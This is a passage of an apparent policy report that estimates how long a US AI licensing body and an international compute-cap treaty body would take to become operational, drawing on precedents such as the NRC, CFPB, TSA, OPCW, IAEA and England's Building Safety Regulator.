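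The same resolution created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* dates its first chemical inspection to 9 June and its first missile inspection to 30 June, about four and seven weeks after the first nuclear inspection. Thorne says the IAEA was faster because its inspectors had already worked together in an established organisation, while the UN had to train and organise its teams from scratch. He led one of the IAEA teams, so he was not a neutral judge, but the dates are consistent with his explanation.

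Iraq could still delay the next stage, long-term monitoring. The Security Council approved plans for it in October 1991, but Iraq did not formally accept them until 26 November 1993. UNSCOM (1994) reported that it moved most of its resources to setting up the monitoring system only after Iraq accepted. UNSCOM had carried out 44 inspections in the 30 months before that, and it completed or started another 29 in the next ten months.

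UNSCOM's fast start did not guarantee that it would find everything. Its chairman later reported that Iraq had hidden a biological weapons programme, including bombs and missile warheads filled with biological agents, according to *Information on biological weapons programme reported hidden*. The inspectors left in 1998. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, UN and IAEA inspectors returned in November 2002.

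### What a predecessor can supply

If Thorne is right, the IAEA saved several weeks in Iraq because it was already an established organisation. The NRC probably saved years because it inherited nearly 2,000 experienced staff, a rulebook and thousands of licences from its predecessor. The same effect appears within the CFPB, which could enforce inherited rules at once but, with mostly new staff, took another ten months to produce its first written examination results.

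Most agencies have some inheritance of this kind. Kelly studied the origins of four US bodies in detail, including the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Homeland Security, and nine more in brief. His main findings were that:

- lawmakers tend to build agencies by combining existing government units
- large agencies are harder to set up than small ones, even when the public and politicians support them
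- a large agency with an unclear remit can cause confusion
- a crisis often prompts lawmakers to act, sometimes after years of campaigning.

This was a four-week course project, so its conclusions are only a starting point. The TSA is a partial exception to the finding about size, since it became one of the largest of these bodies and still met its main hiring deadline. But Kelly was writing about how hard it is to establish an agency, which is partly a political question, and the TSA's screening job was unusually clear.

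Inherited capacity does not explain two of the cases in the table. The IAEA was the slowest to cover its main members, although it had a working inspectorate in 1970. The OPCW had no predecessor but was the fastest to take a first action.

Inheriting an existing organization also has disadvantages. The NRC took over the AEC's engineers and their focus on plant design, and was slow to learn from reactor operators' mistakes. GAO argued in 2003 that the TSA had an advantage over older federal bodies because it could create its working culture from the outset instead of changing an existing one. It is less clear that the TSA benefited much from this, since covert tests kept finding weaknesses in its screening.

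### Preparing for the wrong workload

Lead time alone does not explain why some agencies started faster than others. The OPCW started quickly after governments had spent four years preparing, and its inspectors finished their training just before the first inspections. But the TSA also started quickly with almost no lead time, as did the IAEA's Action Team with none. The EU AI Office had two and a half years before it gained its main powers, but it has not publicly used them to evaluate a model.

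England's Building Safety Regulator is a more serious counterexample. It had a two-year set-up programme, an established parent organisation and a legal power to stop construction, but it still fell far behind.

Parliament created the Building Safety Regulator in 2022 in response to the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017. It began as part of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. On 1 October 2023 it took over the approval of building work on high-rise homes, hospitals and care homes. Developers need its approval at "gateway 2", before building starts, and again at "gateway 3", before anyone moves in. *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026), Hansard's record of a House of Lords debate, gives the legal time limits as 12 weeks for a new building and eight for work on an existing one.

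The Building Safety Regulator received 1,018 gateway 2 applications between October 2023 and mid-September 2024 and approved 146, according to the Fire Protection Association's *FOI reveals number of Gateway 2 applications approved by BSR*. The regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2025) shows that by the end of March 2025 it had made only 45% of its decisions on time, and 2% of those on remediation, which includes replacing dangerous cladding. It still had 1,019 applications open.

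The decision times below come from FIS (2025), a trade body, for early 2025 and from Housing Today (2026) for August 2025. The later figures are official statistics from Building Safety Regulator (2026) for the spring and from the regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) for the autumn and for November 2025.

| Period | New high-rises (weeks) | Remediation (weeks) | Work inside existing buildings (weeks) |
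|---|---|---|---|
| Legal limit | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| January to March 2025 | 36 | – | – |
| August 2025 | 43 | – | – |
| November 2025 | – | 44 | – |
| April to June 2026 | 22 | 35 | 28 |
| 12 weeks to 1 November 2026 | 20 | 32 | 30 |

Some of these figures cover all decisions and others cover only approvals, so small differences between them mean little. The improvement for new high-rises is too large to be due to this mismatch.

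Philip White, who led the regulator until August 2025, and Chris Griffin-McTiernan, its deputy director of operations, explained the delays to the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that September (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). White said that his staff started with "a blank piece of paper". Griffin-McTiernan said that they based their plans on hundreds of assumptions because nobody had run such a system before. The regulator received more applications than it had expected, and they were of worse quality and took more hours each to assess.

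The regulator also depended on other organisations for much of its expertise. A separate team assessed each application, with members from up to four organisations that had their own caseloads. Before an assessment started, assembling the team took six weeks, which was half the legal time limit for deciding an application for a new building.

Early in 2024 the regulator inherited about 50 projects when two organisations stopped providing building control services. It received no records of their earlier checks, so its staff had to start again on every project, including some where the building was already finished. This left them less time for other applications.

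The Building Safety Regulator's set-up programme won a project management award in autumn 2024, when the backlog was already growing. It had delivered an organisation with staff, procedures and computer systems, but had underestimated their workload, which left applicants in a queue. The OPCW's planners instead expected far more chemical plants than members declared, so inspectors had fewer sites to visit than planned.

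Builders were responsible for part of the delay. Of the applications the regulator had decided by March 2025, 69% were invalid, withdrawn or rejected. In some applicants' own computer models, smoke went into the fire exits. But the Lords committee found that the regulator had not made clear what a good application looked like. White said the regulator could have rejected many applications far sooner, but did not want to. A licensing body can meet almost any deadline if it is willing to refuse applications that might have succeeded with better guidance.

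### Did the reforms work?

In June 2025 the government announced new leaders for the regulator, more than 100 extra staff and a fast-track process, according to Construction Management's *MHCLG takes over Building Safety Regulator in major overhaul*. In August an "innovation unit" began handling new high-rises, with more of the experts working in-house. At the end of September the regulator started sending batches of applications to outside engineering firms. It became a separate body in January 2026. In March the government announced £70 million to address the shortage of building inspectors and fire engineers, and in April the regulator introduced a plan to speed up remediation.

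Some of the improvement was already under way. The regulator made 209 decisions in August 2025, up from about 50 a month a year earlier. Griffin-McTiernan attributed the increase to a decision in summer 2024 to recruit more staff. Hiring took six months, and the new staff's work took another three to show up in the figures. But the innovation unit probably deserves much of the credit for the improvement in new high-rises, because approval times for those buildings fell by about half in the unit's first year.

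The regulator's approval rate for new high-rise applications also rose, from 39% in August 2025 to 95% in the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026. Better guidance and better applications could explain the rise, but so could more lenient assessment. No new building that passed gateway 2 has yet reached the final check at gateway 3, so there is little evidence on whether the faster approvals are sound.

Applicants for work inside existing buildings have gained little. The median time for these cases rose from 28 weeks to 30 between the spring and autumn of 2026, and the regulator had more than 1,100 of them open. It had directed resources first to new homes and dangerous cladding.

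The Building Safety Regulator has still not met its legal deadlines. In September 2025 officials were aiming for 13 weeks on new buildings, but by June 2026 the target was 18 weeks. Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2026) records the minister telling the Lords that the early expectations came before the regulator's capacity was fully established. Legal deadlines worked much better for the TSA's screeners and the CFPB's mortgage rule. The TSA could respond by testing and training more people, and the CFPB controlled when it finished writing the rule, but the Building Safety Regulator could not train fire engineers in a few weeks.

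### Skills and equipment

Jobs that require more skill can take longer to fill. The TSA filled tens of thousands of posts in less time than it took to find enough contracting officers. But agencies can still start quickly if they recruit or borrow people who already have relevant expertise. The OPCW trained its first inspectors in 20 weeks because most of them were already chemists, weapons experts or engineers. The IAEA borrowed specialists for Iraq and had them in the country within six weeks.

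Borrowing staff worked less well for the Building Safety Regulator than for the IAEA. Governments released their people for the IAEA's urgent mission, which needed only one team. The regulator needed a new team for each of some 2,000 applications in its first 18 months, and its partners could rarely put that work ahead of their own. At the end of June 2026, it counted 152 of its own staff and 493 outsiders who had worked on applications, but only 64 of the outsiders had joined its integrated teams.

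So borrowed experts seem better suited to a short campaign than to a permanent queue of work. This conclusion rests on only two cases, and the OPCW and the AI bodies provide no direct test of it.

A lack of equipment caused a few specific delays, such as the TSA's with baggage scanners and the IAEA's with measuring devices. The OPCW avoided the problem by buying its equipment before its treaty took effect. Nothing suggests that a lack of equipment delayed the first actions of the NRC or the CFPB.

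### Money, hiring rules and directors

Several bodies started quickly with little money, or with money that came late. The NRC was issuing orders months before Congress passed the agency's first funding bill, and the IAEA had no budget for its work in Iraq. The OPCW was short of cash when it carried out its first inspections. The CFPB had guaranteed funding but took almost two years to produce its first examination results. Britain's AI testing institute started with £100 million and America's with $10 million, but they published their first results after 13 and 12 months respectively.

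Money had more effect on growth. AISI has tested far more models than its American counterpart has publicly reported on, and the OPCW delayed hiring when contributions were late. Even the TSA had funding trouble at first. In January 2002 it had about 15 employees and expected to need more than 60,000 by the end of the year. TSA and Transportation Department leaders told Congress that late funding and restrictions on spending had undermined the agency's ability to meet its deadlines, but it still met the passenger screening deadline.

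Freedom from normal hiring rules may have helped more than the money. The TSA could recruit screeners outside the usual federal system, and AISI had more flexibility on pay and nationality than the EU AI Office. Officials at the Building Safety Regulator mentioned no such exemption, and the regulator needed six months to recruit a civil servant.

An emergency can persuade lawmakers to grant such exemptions, but it does not always make them hurry. Congress passed the TSA's founding law about ten weeks after the September 11 attacks. Britain's regulator did not start approving building work until more than six years after the Grenfell fire.

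A confirmed head matters most when the law reserves powers for that person. The lack of a director kept the CFPB from examining nonbanks, though unfinished preparation may explain part of the delay. The TSA's founding law avoided this problem by letting the Transportation Secretary stand in, and the NRC's reviews and inspections continued under acting officials. The American AI testing body has had a harder time without a permanent director, but its small budget and uncertain position in government make it hard to isolate the cause.

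### A small sample of survivors

Ten cases, counting Iraq and the Building Safety Regulator, are too few to separate seven possible causes, especially when several causes occur in the same case. The TSA had urgent political backing, looser hiring rules, working checkpoints to take over and jobs that many people could learn quickly. Nobody can tell from its record how it would have done if one of these had been missing.

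Comparisons within a single body explain differences in speed more reliably than any ranking of the ten bodies, because more of the background stays the same. The TSA put screeners in place faster than scanners, the OPCW was quicker at weapons sites than at chemical plants, and in Iraq the IAEA found in months what it had missed for years. These explanations still rest on a handful of examples.

The choice of cases is another weakness. Anderson-Samways and colleagues warned that researchers had mostly picked precedents for regulating advanced AI by intuition and had probably missed important lessons as a result. Their systematic search of US agencies put the EPA far ahead, with nearly twice the next agency's overall score on one measure, but the EPA is not among the ten cases. The NRC is on their published list of high scorers, but the CFPB and the TSA are not. Even their list would not give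 a typical ramp-up time, because they sought agencies that resemble a future AI regulator rather than a representative sample of start-ups.

Well-known agencies also tend to be ones that survived. UNSCOM is the only body among these cases that its founders replaced outright, and people remember it partly for its dramatic inspections. Bodies that lawmakers proposed but never created have no founding date, so they cannot appear in the table, and neither can a treaty organisation whose treaty never takes effect. If too few countries had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's preparatory commission might have spent years writing procedures for inspections that never happened. Leaving out such failures makes new bodies look faster than they are and probably understates how often they wait for others to act.

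## How long a national AI licensing body would take

Based on how long earlier bodies took for each step, a US licensing body for AI would need a little over three years to make its first binding decision on a model. If it matched the fastest precedent at every step, it would still need about 17 months. The bills before Congress set deadlines of 60 days to a year, but mostly for opening an office, writing rules or starting a testing programme.

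### Deadlines in the current proposals

The bill that would license auditors is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days from enactment to finish three sets of rules:

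- the minimum contents of a developer's safety framework, which explains how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks
- the licensing and oversight of independent verification organisations (IVOs)
- which changes to a model or a framework are large enough to trigger new duties.

All three must go through notice-and-comment rulemaking. Within a year of enactment, developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a framework and hire an outside auditor to check that they follow it. That deadline would apply even if the rules were late, so companies might have to write their frameworks before they knew the detailed requirements.

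The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and hand over materials such as code and training data on request. Anyone who released a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill does not set a standard that models must pass.

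The Hawley-Blumenthal ban has no start date, so it would presumably apply from enactment, up to 90 days before developers had a programme to join. Until then, either nobody could release a large model or the department would have to not enforce the ban. Within 360 days the department would also have to recommend a permanent system, possibly including licensing, to Congress, which would then have to pass a second law to create it.

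The shortest deadline is in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a draft that would put the government's existing AI testing centre into law under a new name. The committee advanced the underlying bill in the same week as the draft, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The draft would authorise $20 million a year, twice what the centre gets now, and let it hire up to 15 experts outside normal federal pay rules. But the centre could not regulate anyone, and no government could regulate a company using information that company had given the centre. A later licensing body might therefore inherit the centre's experts and methods but little of its evidence.

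| Proposal | Deadlines after enactment | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Three sets of rules: 180 days; developers' frameworks and first audits: 1 year | Only through emergency orders |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Testing programme: 90 days; plan for permanent oversight: 360 days | Yes, if the developer does not take part in testing |
| House Science draft | Centre: 60 days; director: 3 months; definition of the AI systems it covers: 180 days | None |

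Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body, with reviews of up to thirty days. Such a body could avoid federal hiring rules and would not have to wait for Congress to fund it. But it would depend on money from the companies it reviewed, an arrangement the NRC chose to avoid in 1975 when it sent its fees to the Treasury.

None of the bills has become law. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September 2026, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented her own framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down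 On AI Harms*).

Democrats take over the majority in January 2027, and an industry coalition has already asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026). Bills not passed by then will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The times below start at enactment, so they exclude the wait for a bill to pass.

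### An office created in one line

Critics of the July FRONTIER Act object that it barely creates the office it relies on. The bill establishes the Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions, which provides only for appointment by the Commerce Secretary. It authorises no money for the office and gives it no special hiring power.

The sponsors' June draft was much more generous. It would have given the work to the existing testing centre, then called CAISI. The Office of Rep. Trahan summarised the draft as authorising $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, plus fees from auditors and large developers. CAISI could also have paid technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows. The July bill kept only a narrow power to charge fees, and it moved the work from CAISI, which had some staff, to an office that had none.

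Supporters of the bill have mostly defended other parts of it. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" and narrower limits on state law, but wanted further improvements. On funding, supporters could reply that Congress usually pays for agencies through separate spending laws, so the office could still get money. The NRC managed for months without its first funding bill, but it had staff and money from its predecessor, and the Under Secretary would start with neither.

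Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on 19 November 2026, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). Under the July version, the Commerce Secretary could appoint the head without a Senate vote. Requiring Senate confirmation would give the head more standing with companies and other departments, but it could delay the start, as it did at the CFPB.

A slow appointment would use up much of the time for writing rules. The NRC's first commissioners took office 104 days after their founding law was signed. At that pace, a new Under Secretary would have 76 days left to draft three sets of rules, collect comments and answer them. If the office already had staff, they could start drafting before the Under Secretary took office.

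### From enactment to a first decision

The example below is for a body that licenses private auditors and then makes a binding decision on a model with the help of an auditor's review. No current bill contains exactly this sequence, but the sequence combines the main tasks that the proposals would give to government. Each duration comes from one of the earlier bodies and is rounded to whole months.

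| Step | Can it overlap? | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint a head | Only with preparatory work, if the law reserves powers for the head | 2 months: Elizabeth Warren starts building the CFPB | 3 months: NRC commissioners | 17 months: CFPB director |
| Hire specialists | Yes, with rule-writing | 7 months: OPCW inspectors | 13 months: AISI's first 30 or so technical staff | 30 months: EU AI Office reaches 145 staff |
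| Write rules | Yes, with hiring | 6 months: CFPB rule on money transfers, from its opening | 18 months: CFPB mortgage rule, from its opening to the final text | 33 months: the same rule, from proposal to taking effect |
| License auditors | Slightly, if applicants prepare early | 5 months: Building Safety Regulator, autumn 2026 | 8 months: the same body, early 2025 | 10 months: the same body, August 2025 |
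| Review a first model | No | 3 months: US AI Safety Institute, from access to published test | 10 months: CFPB, from opening to first written results | 20 months: NRC decisions on early site work, 1975 |
| **Total, with hiring and rule-writing in parallel** | | **17 months** | **39 months** | **80 months** |
| **Total, one step at a time** | | **23 months** | **52 months** | **110 months** |

The totals are this report's own calculations and do not come from the bills or any published forecast. Each parallel total is the sum of the time to appoint a head, the longer of the hiring and rule-writing times, and the times for the last two steps. In the middle case, that is 3 + 18 + 8 + 10 = 39 months.

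The slow total is probably too pessimistic. It assumes that every step goes badly, and it adds together two delays that overlapped at the CFPB, which worked on its mortgage rule while it had no director. But it leaves out the longest precedent for a rule, the NRC's fire safety rule, which took more than five and a half years. The fast total is optimistic because no single body in the record was quick at every step. The OPCW, for example, hired quickly but had already spent years on its procedures.

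The middle total fits the closest real case reasonably well. The EU AI Office took 31 months from its creation to its first action under its main legal powers, and that action was only a request for information. A decision on a model, based on the work of newly licensed auditors, would be considerably harder.

The first auditor's licence would come before the first ruling on a model, and it would also be an enforceable decision. It would take 14 months in the fast case, 29 in the middle case and 60 in the slow case. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed auditor, which they could not do until one existed. The yearly check on whether a company follows its own framework could start sooner, because the auditor for that check needs relevant expertise but no licence.

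The calculation also shows that some shortcuts would save less time than they seem to. If Congress let the new body skip notice and comment and issue its rules almost immediately, the middle total would fall by only five months, because hiring would still take 13 months. Letting an existing official use the head's powers from the first day would save about three months in the middle case and 17 in the slow one, so it would mainly protect against a long vacancy. Congress did this in the TSA's founding law.

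### Would a handful of companies be easier to license?

One objection to these estimates is that the earlier bodies had far more to regulate. The NRC took over about 11,000 licences, and the CFPB had thousands of lenders to supervise. Very few companies can afford to train the most advanced AI models. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, described the act as focusing only on a "handful of companies".

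The bill would also help the office keep that number small. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending if they began to cover companies whose work posed no catastrophic risk, but could not lower them. The OPCW's quick coverage of its short list of weapons sites also supports the objection.

But having few companies to regulate mainly shortens the time to full coverage. Before its first decision, the body would still have to appoint a head, hire specialists, write rules and license at least one auditor, whether it regulated five companies or 500. It would also have to judge its first case well, and the methods for that are immature, as Nguyen and colleagues warned.

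The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules reflect this problem. Each applicant for an auditor's licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, rather than apply a standard test, together with a plan for keeping them up to date. The Under Secretary would then have to find every part of the plan adequate, with advice from expert panels if needed. If technology made an auditor's methods obsolete, the Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence. So the office would need enough expertise to judge the auditors' methods, even though the auditors would do most of the testing.

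Auditors would also have to apply a demanding standard. Under the bill, a developer's safety measures are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. An auditor might have to compare faster drug discovery with a small chance that the model helps someone make a biological weapon. There is no agreed way to estimate the benefits or the risk, let alone to weigh one against the other.

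The small number of companies therefore helps the body more with some questions than with others. Checking whether a company followed its own written procedures is ordinary audit work, and with only a few companies, a new body could probably cover them all in its first year. Deciding whether those procedures make a model safe enough is a new kind of judgement. Unsettled questions helped slow the CFPB's examiners, and the first AI cases would raise many more such questions. With so few companies, each early decision would also set a precedent for most of the industry, which is a good reason not to rush it.

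### Emergency powers as a stopgap

The FRONTIER Act has one power that might work long before the rest of the system. The Commerce Secretary could order a company to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan summarises how this would work:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary finding and issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
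2. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
3. The company can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

A company that broke an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. The Secretary's office already exists, so in principle the Secretary could use the power soon after enactment, without waiting for the Under Secretary or for licensed auditors.

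In practice the Secretary would need evidence. Under the bill, warnings would come mainly from auditors, who would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours of identifying it. But there might be no licensed auditors for 14 months or more. Until then the Secretary would have to rely on companies' own incident reports, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and the existing testing centre. The US AI Safety Institute took about three months to go from its first access agreements to a published test, twice as long as a provisional order would last. An urgent test could be much narrower and faster, but it would still need people who could run it.

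So the stopgap would suit an obvious danger, such as a model that had already escaped its developer's control. It would be less useful for a model whose risks only careful testing could reveal, and finding such risks is the main reason to have a licensing body. The bill would make these orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so other departments could not step in if Commerce was slow. It would also stop states from imposing new duties of their own on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks.

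Voluntary arrangements already fill part of the gap. Under Executive Order 14409, companies can submit new models for a 30-day government review before giving them to operators of critical infrastructure, according to Legis1. The order set a 1 August 2026 deadline for defining which models this covers. Agencies use a classified assessment of a model's hacking abilities to decide whether it qualifies, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy*. Leading AI executives also signed a safety accord with President Trump on 29 September, and Lau and colleagues describe it as voluntary.

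These arrangements could give officials practice before a licensing law passes, and the new body could perhaps take over some trained staff. But companies can withdraw from the arrangements, and a regulator would learn little about biological weapons or loss of control from a review focused on hacking.

### How many models would come first?

Developers would release many new models before the body made its first decision. Anthropic's 2026 announcements give a rough idea of the pace. The company gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, and released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. These major launches were three and a half months apart on average. If a licensing law had taken effect on 1 January 2026, all three models would have come out before the body's first decision, even on the fastest timetable.

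| Timetable | Time to first decision | Major launches by one company at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 17 months | About 5 |
| Middle | 39 months | About 11 |
| Slow | 80 months | About 23 |

These numbers are for one developer, so three companies releasing models at the same pace would triple them. They also leave out Anthropic's other models, such as Claude Opus 5.5. But the pace could fall. In September both Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow their development of AI, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Anthropic still launched Fable 5.2 two months later, though that model may have been nearly finished by the time of the pledge. Nobody can sensibly predict the pace of releases 80 months ahead, so the last row is only an illustration.

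The pace of releases would remain a problem after the first decision. If each review took ten months, as in the middle case, a developer releasing a major model every three and a half months would have about three under review at any time. It would have to either hold back finished models or release them without a decision. A three-month review would end shortly before the next release. Auditors who assess a developer's procedures continuously, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, could avoid most of this queue, but only if procedures approved for one model were still adequate for the next.

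## How long an international body enforcing a compute cap would take

Judging by earlier treaties, an international body enforcing a compute cap would need about nine and a half years from the decision to negotiate until it was checking every site it covers. If it matched the fastest precedent at every step, it would need 32 months. In both cases, about 70% of the time would pass before the treaty took effect.

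The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is much more ambitious. It would ban training above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Governments would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find their AI chips and gather them at monitored sites.

### Deadlines in the draft

The draft would create an Executive Council, which would at first have only the United States and China as members and would make its main decisions by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would keep the register of chips, track new chips and coordinate inspections.

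| Task | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Find all clusters above 16 H100s or their equivalent, move them to declared sites and register them | 120 days from entry into force |
| Update the register | At least every 90 days |
| Announce a planned transfer of chips | 14 days ahead |
| Admit a challenge inspection | 24 hours after the Council calls for it |
| Respond to another member's concern | 36 hours to acknowledge it, 5 days to explain |
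| Confirm an urgent change to the thresholds | 30 days, or the change lapses |
| Review the agreement | After 3 years, then every 3 years |
| Leave the agreement | 12 months' notice |

The draft sets no deadline for the technical body to have a director, staff or inspectors. It also does not specify how many countries must ratify the agreement or when it takes effect. A separate plan, which starts with joint declarations and reaches the full agreement at the fourth of six stages, has no dates either.

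Yet the technical body would be busiest in the first few months, because it would have to approve every transfer of chips and owners of small clusters would all be moving theirs then.

An appendix to the draft spreads the search for chips over two years, starting with the largest clusters. The last column below shows how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the 10^24 limit, according to Scher and colleagues' calculations.

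| Cluster size (H100s or equivalent) | Authorities find it by | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

This schedule conflicts with the main text, which gives governments 120 days to register clusters of every size down to 16 H100s. The appendix is more realistic about small clusters. Its dates also roughly match how long clusters of these sizes would need to complete a banned run. But a cluster between two of the listed sizes could finish before authorities find it. One with 5,000 H100s would need about two days, and authorities might not find it until day 10.

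### From decision to full coverage

The next table matches each step with a precedent, mostly from the IAEA or the OPCW. Two figures come from START I, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, because it is a closer model for a deal between two rival powers. One figure comes from the draft's own plan.

| Step | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate the text | 11 months: IAEA model safeguards agreement | 41 months: IAEA Additional Protocol, from the Board's endorsement of stronger safeguards | 108 months: START I |
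| Bring it into force | 11 months: Finland's safeguards agreement, after the model text | 40 months: START I | 51 months: Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Recruit and train inspectors | 7 months: first OPCW inspectors | 26 months: OPCW reaches 205 inspectors | 48 months: IAEA inspectorate grows from 43 to 120 |
| Collect declarations | 1 month: the promptest third of OPCW members | 8 months: 70% of OPCW members | 44 months: 96% of OPCW members |
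| Install monitoring at declared sites | 9 months: OPCW visits to all original members' weapons sites | 25 months: IAEA agreements for plants in Euratom countries | 36 months: OPCW access to American chemical plants |
| Find undeclared chips | 3 months: Iraq in 1991 | 24 months: last stage of the draft's search | 120 months: Iraq under ordinary safeguards |
| **Total from entry into force** | **10 months** | **33 months** | **120 months** |
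| **Total from the decision to negotiate** | **32 months** | **114 months** | **279 months** |

The totals assume that inspectors train while governments ratify the treaty, so training adds no time. After entry into force, monitoring follows the declarations, and the search for undeclared chips runs alongside both. The middle total is therefore 41 + 40 + 8 + 25 = 114 months. In the slow case, the search takes longer than declarations and monitoring combined, so it determines the time needed after entry into force.

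The first inspection could come much earlier than full coverage. If the body matched the OPCW's 33 days, it would carry out its first inspection about 23 months after the decision in the fast case and 82 months in the middle case.

Governments may not want to pay inspectors before they know the treaty will take effect. The OPCW's members waited until they had enough ratifications. If training started only at entry into force, full coverage would take six months longer in the fast case and 18 months longer in the middle case.

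The fast total is optimistic. The IAEA's members wrote their model agreement in 11 months, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty had already settled the main obligations. Inspectors in Iraq had exceptional powers because the country had just lost a war. The slow total is not a forecast either, although the Chemical Weapons Convention took about 24 years to negotiate, even longer than START I.

A long delay would also weaken the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train when talks begin would take about 5 × 10^22 after 32 months. After a little over four years it would take 10^22, the level below which the draft requires no approval. The draft would ban research into more efficient training, but only once the treaty took effect. Negotiators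 could lower the thresholds, but the body would then have to find even smaller clusters.

### Methods that work now

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long each verification method would take to develop. Inspectors could use some methods almost immediately if governments let them into data centres.

| Method | Development time |
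|---|---|
| Registering chips and counting them in person | Under 1 year |
| Confirming that chips are switched off | Under 1 year |
| Limiting the data that flows between groups of chips | Under 1 year |
| Monitoring everything that enters or leaves a site | Under 2 years |
| Sensors that record chips' power use and network traffic | 1–3 years |
| Re-running parts of a declared training run to check it | 1–5 years |
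| Locating chips by the time they take to answer a signal | 2–4 years |
| Sealing a second processor in with each chip to monitor it | 2–5 years |

The limit on data flow is the most interesting of the quick methods because inspectors would not need to see any code. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions can work in small groups. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with only slow connections between groups. The site could still run a chatbot but could not efficiently train a large model across all its chips. The method might block some permitted uses, such as generating video, and better techniques for training over slow connections could defeat it.

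Limiting data exchange between groups of chips would not be enough to enforce the draft's cap of 10^24 operations, because a single group of 128 H100s could reach it in about three months without exchanging data with other groups. Inspectors would need much smaller groups or a second method.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three rely on people: national intelligence, whistleblowers and staff interviews. Governments could use these with relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose loyal staff for a secret project. The other three rely on features built into chips or on devices attached to them, and states could probably get around those until the technology improves.

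The study by Baker and colleagues covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months, but a developer with 1,000 H100s could reach the draft's limit in 12 days. The study's conclusions are therefore more encouraging for a cap on the largest models than for the draft's cap.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware methods and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. For example, a chip that securely counts its own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, according to an estimate cited there, and another four years to come into wide use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If work on such chips began with the negotiations, they might be ready at about the time the treaty took effect on the middle timetable. On the fast timetable they would not be ready, and the body would have to rely on people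 at the sites.

The draft requires American and Chinese inspectors to be on site to approve each run in the middle band. Keeping people on site takes a lot of staff, as the OPCW found at American weapons destruction plants. Equipment could do some of this work, but when the world had only a few million advanced AI chips, Scher and Thiergart expected that making enough sensors could take up to a couple of years. Epoch AI now counts several times as many chips.

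### Could two powers move faster?

Supporters of a cap could object that these precedents involved dozens of governments and little sense of emergency. The draft needs only two countries to start. Baker and colleagues cite the responses to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 11 attacks as evidence that a severe threat can produce quick cooperation, even between rivals.

Two countries could also use their own inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the On-Site Inspection Agency, which the United States created in 1988 to carry out a missile treaty with the Soviet Union. Later, under START I, the agency trained American inspectors, organised their visits and escorted Russian inspectors around American sites. Unlike the IAEA, national agencies like this would not have to recruit from around the world or get a Board to approve each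 inspector.

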